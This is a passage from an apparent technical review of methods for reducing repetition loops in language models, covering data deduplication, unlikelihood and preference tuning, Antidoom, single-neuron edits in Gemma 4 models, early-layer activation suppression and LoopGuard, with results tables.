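In the third set, any five neighbouring sentences shared at most one token, usually the full stop. A model trained on those passages almost never looped, even though the passages made no sense as a whole. Guan and Huang explain the result by how far back each model learned to use earlier text, but the result fits the account based on repeats at least as well. The random sentences that led to the most loops also reused recent tokens more often than the ordinary passages did.

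Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on instructions. They gave each version openings from Wikipedia and measured repeated word pairs under greedy decoding.

| Fine-tuning data | Repeated pairs in the data | Repeated pairs in the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | not applicable | 47.8% |
| Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers | 5.5% | 15.1% |
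| Alpaca and Wikipedia sentences | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia sentences in instruction format | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Instruction tuning greatly reduced repetition only when the training data contained little repetition. The data sets also differ in content and style, so the amount of repetition in them may not be the only cause of the difference in results.

Other results count against the claim that this one reason explains every method. DITTO penalises repeats more directly than the others, yet it had the smallest effect of the penalty methods that Li and colleagues tested. SimCTG barely reduced repetition without contrastive search. Li and colleagues include SimCTG in their account because it also concerns earlier tokens, but they did not test it.

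Sequence-level unlikelihood training is a more serious exception. It penalises repeats in the model's own output, and it was the most effective method in Welleck and colleagues' experiments. They also tried penalising a random 10% of the tokens the model had written. On their validation articles, this reduced seq-rep-4 from 0.429 to 0.253, while targeting repeated phrases reduced it to 0.130. The greedy output was full of loops, so many of the random tokens must have been part of one, but none of those loops came from the training data.

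Removing repeats from what a model learns is enough to prevent most loops in small models. Penalising the loops a model writes is also effective.

### Tuning current models against loops

Developers of newer models also train a model on its own output. The 27-billion-parameter model in *One Byte, One Token*, which reads and writes single bytes, went through several rounds of this training. Its developers collected 61,600 of its answers and classed 11.9% as faulty because they were repetitive or reached the length limit.

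They first used preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer in each pair was clean and the other was the most repetitive one available. The score of an answer was

r = β × [log p(tuned model) − log p(reference model)] ÷ length

and the loss was

loss = −log σ(r(clean) − r(faulty) − γ) − α × log p(clean) ÷ length

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first term is small when the clean answer's score exceeds the faulty one's by more than the margin γ. The second term keeps the clean answer probable. Dividing by length matters because the faulty answer was longer in 99% of pairs, with a median length of 4,918 bytes compared with 634 for the clean answer.

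Preference tuning reduced the share of faulty answers to 7.7%, but it damaged the model's reasoning. On 300 school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and the average answer became three times as long. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% when the developers fine-tuned the model on its own clean answers before preference tuning.

A later round reduced the share of faulty answers to 0.2%, but mostly because the model had nearly stopped reasoning before it answered. In 211 of 252 answers, the reasoning was shorter than 60 characters. The rule for choosing pairs had favoured the shortest correct answer, so the model learned to be brief as well as to avoid loops. The developers then changed the rule so that the two answers in a pair would have similar lengths and amounts of reasoning.

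Supervised tuning, which trains only on good examples, worked better for loops in long documents. With 200 clean long examples, the repetition rate on one long Chinese task fell from 20% to 0%. However, the 20% was only 2 loops in 10 attempts, and if the 0% also comes from 10 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. A larger set of 513 Chinese examples reduced repetition on English inputs only from 2 in 10 to 1 in 10. Two attempts at preference tuning, with about 200 pairs each, did not help, and in one of them repetition increased. The developers say they have not cured the problem.

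Lazaridis and colleagues tested Antidoom, a form of preference tuning that Liquid AI published in 2026. It builds preference pairs at the point where a loop begins, so the model becomes more likely to choose a different token there. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 20,000 of these pairs and tested it on 400 new prompts that often caused loops. The original model looped on 181 of the prompts, and the tuned model looped on none.

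The amount of training was critical. When training used all of the pairs instead of stopping early, the model looped on 26 prompts and scored much lower on six of seven tests of general ability. A small Gemma 4 model had only 2,080 pairs to train on, and its loop count stayed at 18 out of 96.

Even the successful version didn't always finish its answers. Of the 181 outputs that had looped before the tuning, 113 still ran to the length limit, though without a detected loop. A model can therefore have a loop count of zero and still leave answers unfinished.

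### Editing single neurons

Lazaridis and colleagues also tried to stop loops without training, by changing a few weights in the four Gemma 4 models. They estimated how much each neuron in a chosen layer raised or lowered the probability of the loop's next token. Then they changed the neurons with the largest effects and generated complete texts to see which edits worked.

In E2B, the smallest model, reversing the sign of just one neuron's output removed all 13 loops from the 128 outputs the researchers used to choose the edit. Setting the three strongest loop-promoting neurons to zero had left four loops, apparently because other neurons took over.

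The result was much weaker on prompts and random seeds that were not used to choose the edit. The 26B model in the table has many small subnetworks called experts and uses only some of them for each token, so the researchers switched off experts instead of neurons.

| Model | Edit | Loops before, of 96 | Loops after, of 96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E2B | One neuron reversed | 6 | 4 |
| E2B | One reversed, one amplified | 6 | 1 |
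| E4B | Three neurons set to zero | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | Three experts switched off | 9 | 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons set to zero | 13 | 3 |

The single-neuron edit prevented five loops and caused three new ones. The two-neuron edit worked better, but the answers became less complete. On lists with a known length, E2B gave 80% of the items before the edit and 70% after it.

The best edit for each model reduced the total from 46 loops in 384 outputs to 12. All of the loops came from reworded versions of the prompts used to choose the edits, so this is weak evidence about other tasks. As a control, the researchers made edits of the same size to random neurons or experts. The chosen edits clearly did better than the random ones in E4B, but not in the 26B model.

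The method for finding neurons was also unstable. When the researchers applied it to different loops from the same prompt, the rankings of neurons had little in common. They had therefore probably not found a fixed "loop neuron", and every proposed edit needs testing on complete texts.

When the larger models could generate 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they often reworded an uncertain fact endlessly instead of repeating the same text exactly. In one output about the episodes of a television series, the model wrote that it was looping and then started the list again. An edit that suppresses repetition doesn't give the model the fact it is missing.

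### Suppressing activity in early layers

Other methods change the model's activity while it runs, without changing its weights. The 2026 study of early layers by Zhang and colleagues compares what a layer adds at matching points in successive copies of a loop. Based on this comparison, it selects one layer and the parts of that layer's activity most associated with looping, then weakens those parts for every later prompt.

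The researchers tested this on three models that accept images, using images and texts designed to cause loops. The figures are the shares of outputs that looped before and after the change.

| Model | Loop-causing images | Optimised text | A second text method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 92% → 16% | 96% → 56% | 100% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 60% | 32% → 28% |
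| LLaVA-7B | 88% → 8% | 76% → 0% | not tested |

The loop rate fell by an average of 57%, but more than half of the outputs still looped in three of the tests with text. Blocking repeated n-grams did better in every test except two, where both methods reached zero, and never left more than 4% of outputs looping. Changing the activity has the advantage of not forbidding any sequence outright. It also did little harm to ordinary answers, with accuracy on general knowledge questions falling by at most 2 percentage points in the text-only models.

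The researchers also tested whether the selected activity causes the loops. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they replaced it with the values from a matching prompt that didn't loop. This stopped 80% of the loops, while replacing an equally large random selection stopped 40%. But adding the looping values to a normal prompt did not start a loop. The early activity therefore contributes to these loops but isn't enough to cause one. The researchers provoked these loops deliberately, so the method may work differently on loops that GPT-2 produces on its own.

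LoopGuard deletes repeated blocks from a model's stored record of the text, but only after a loop has begun. Xu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind DITTO, tested it on two models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. With a version that deleted text from the record throughout generation, 79.8% of outputs still looped, compared with 1.3% for the full method, which waits for several signs of a loop. The researchers warn that it may miss a passage that repeats the same idea in new words. It was also triggered an average of about five times per text, because the model's weights were unchanged and it kept returning to repetition.
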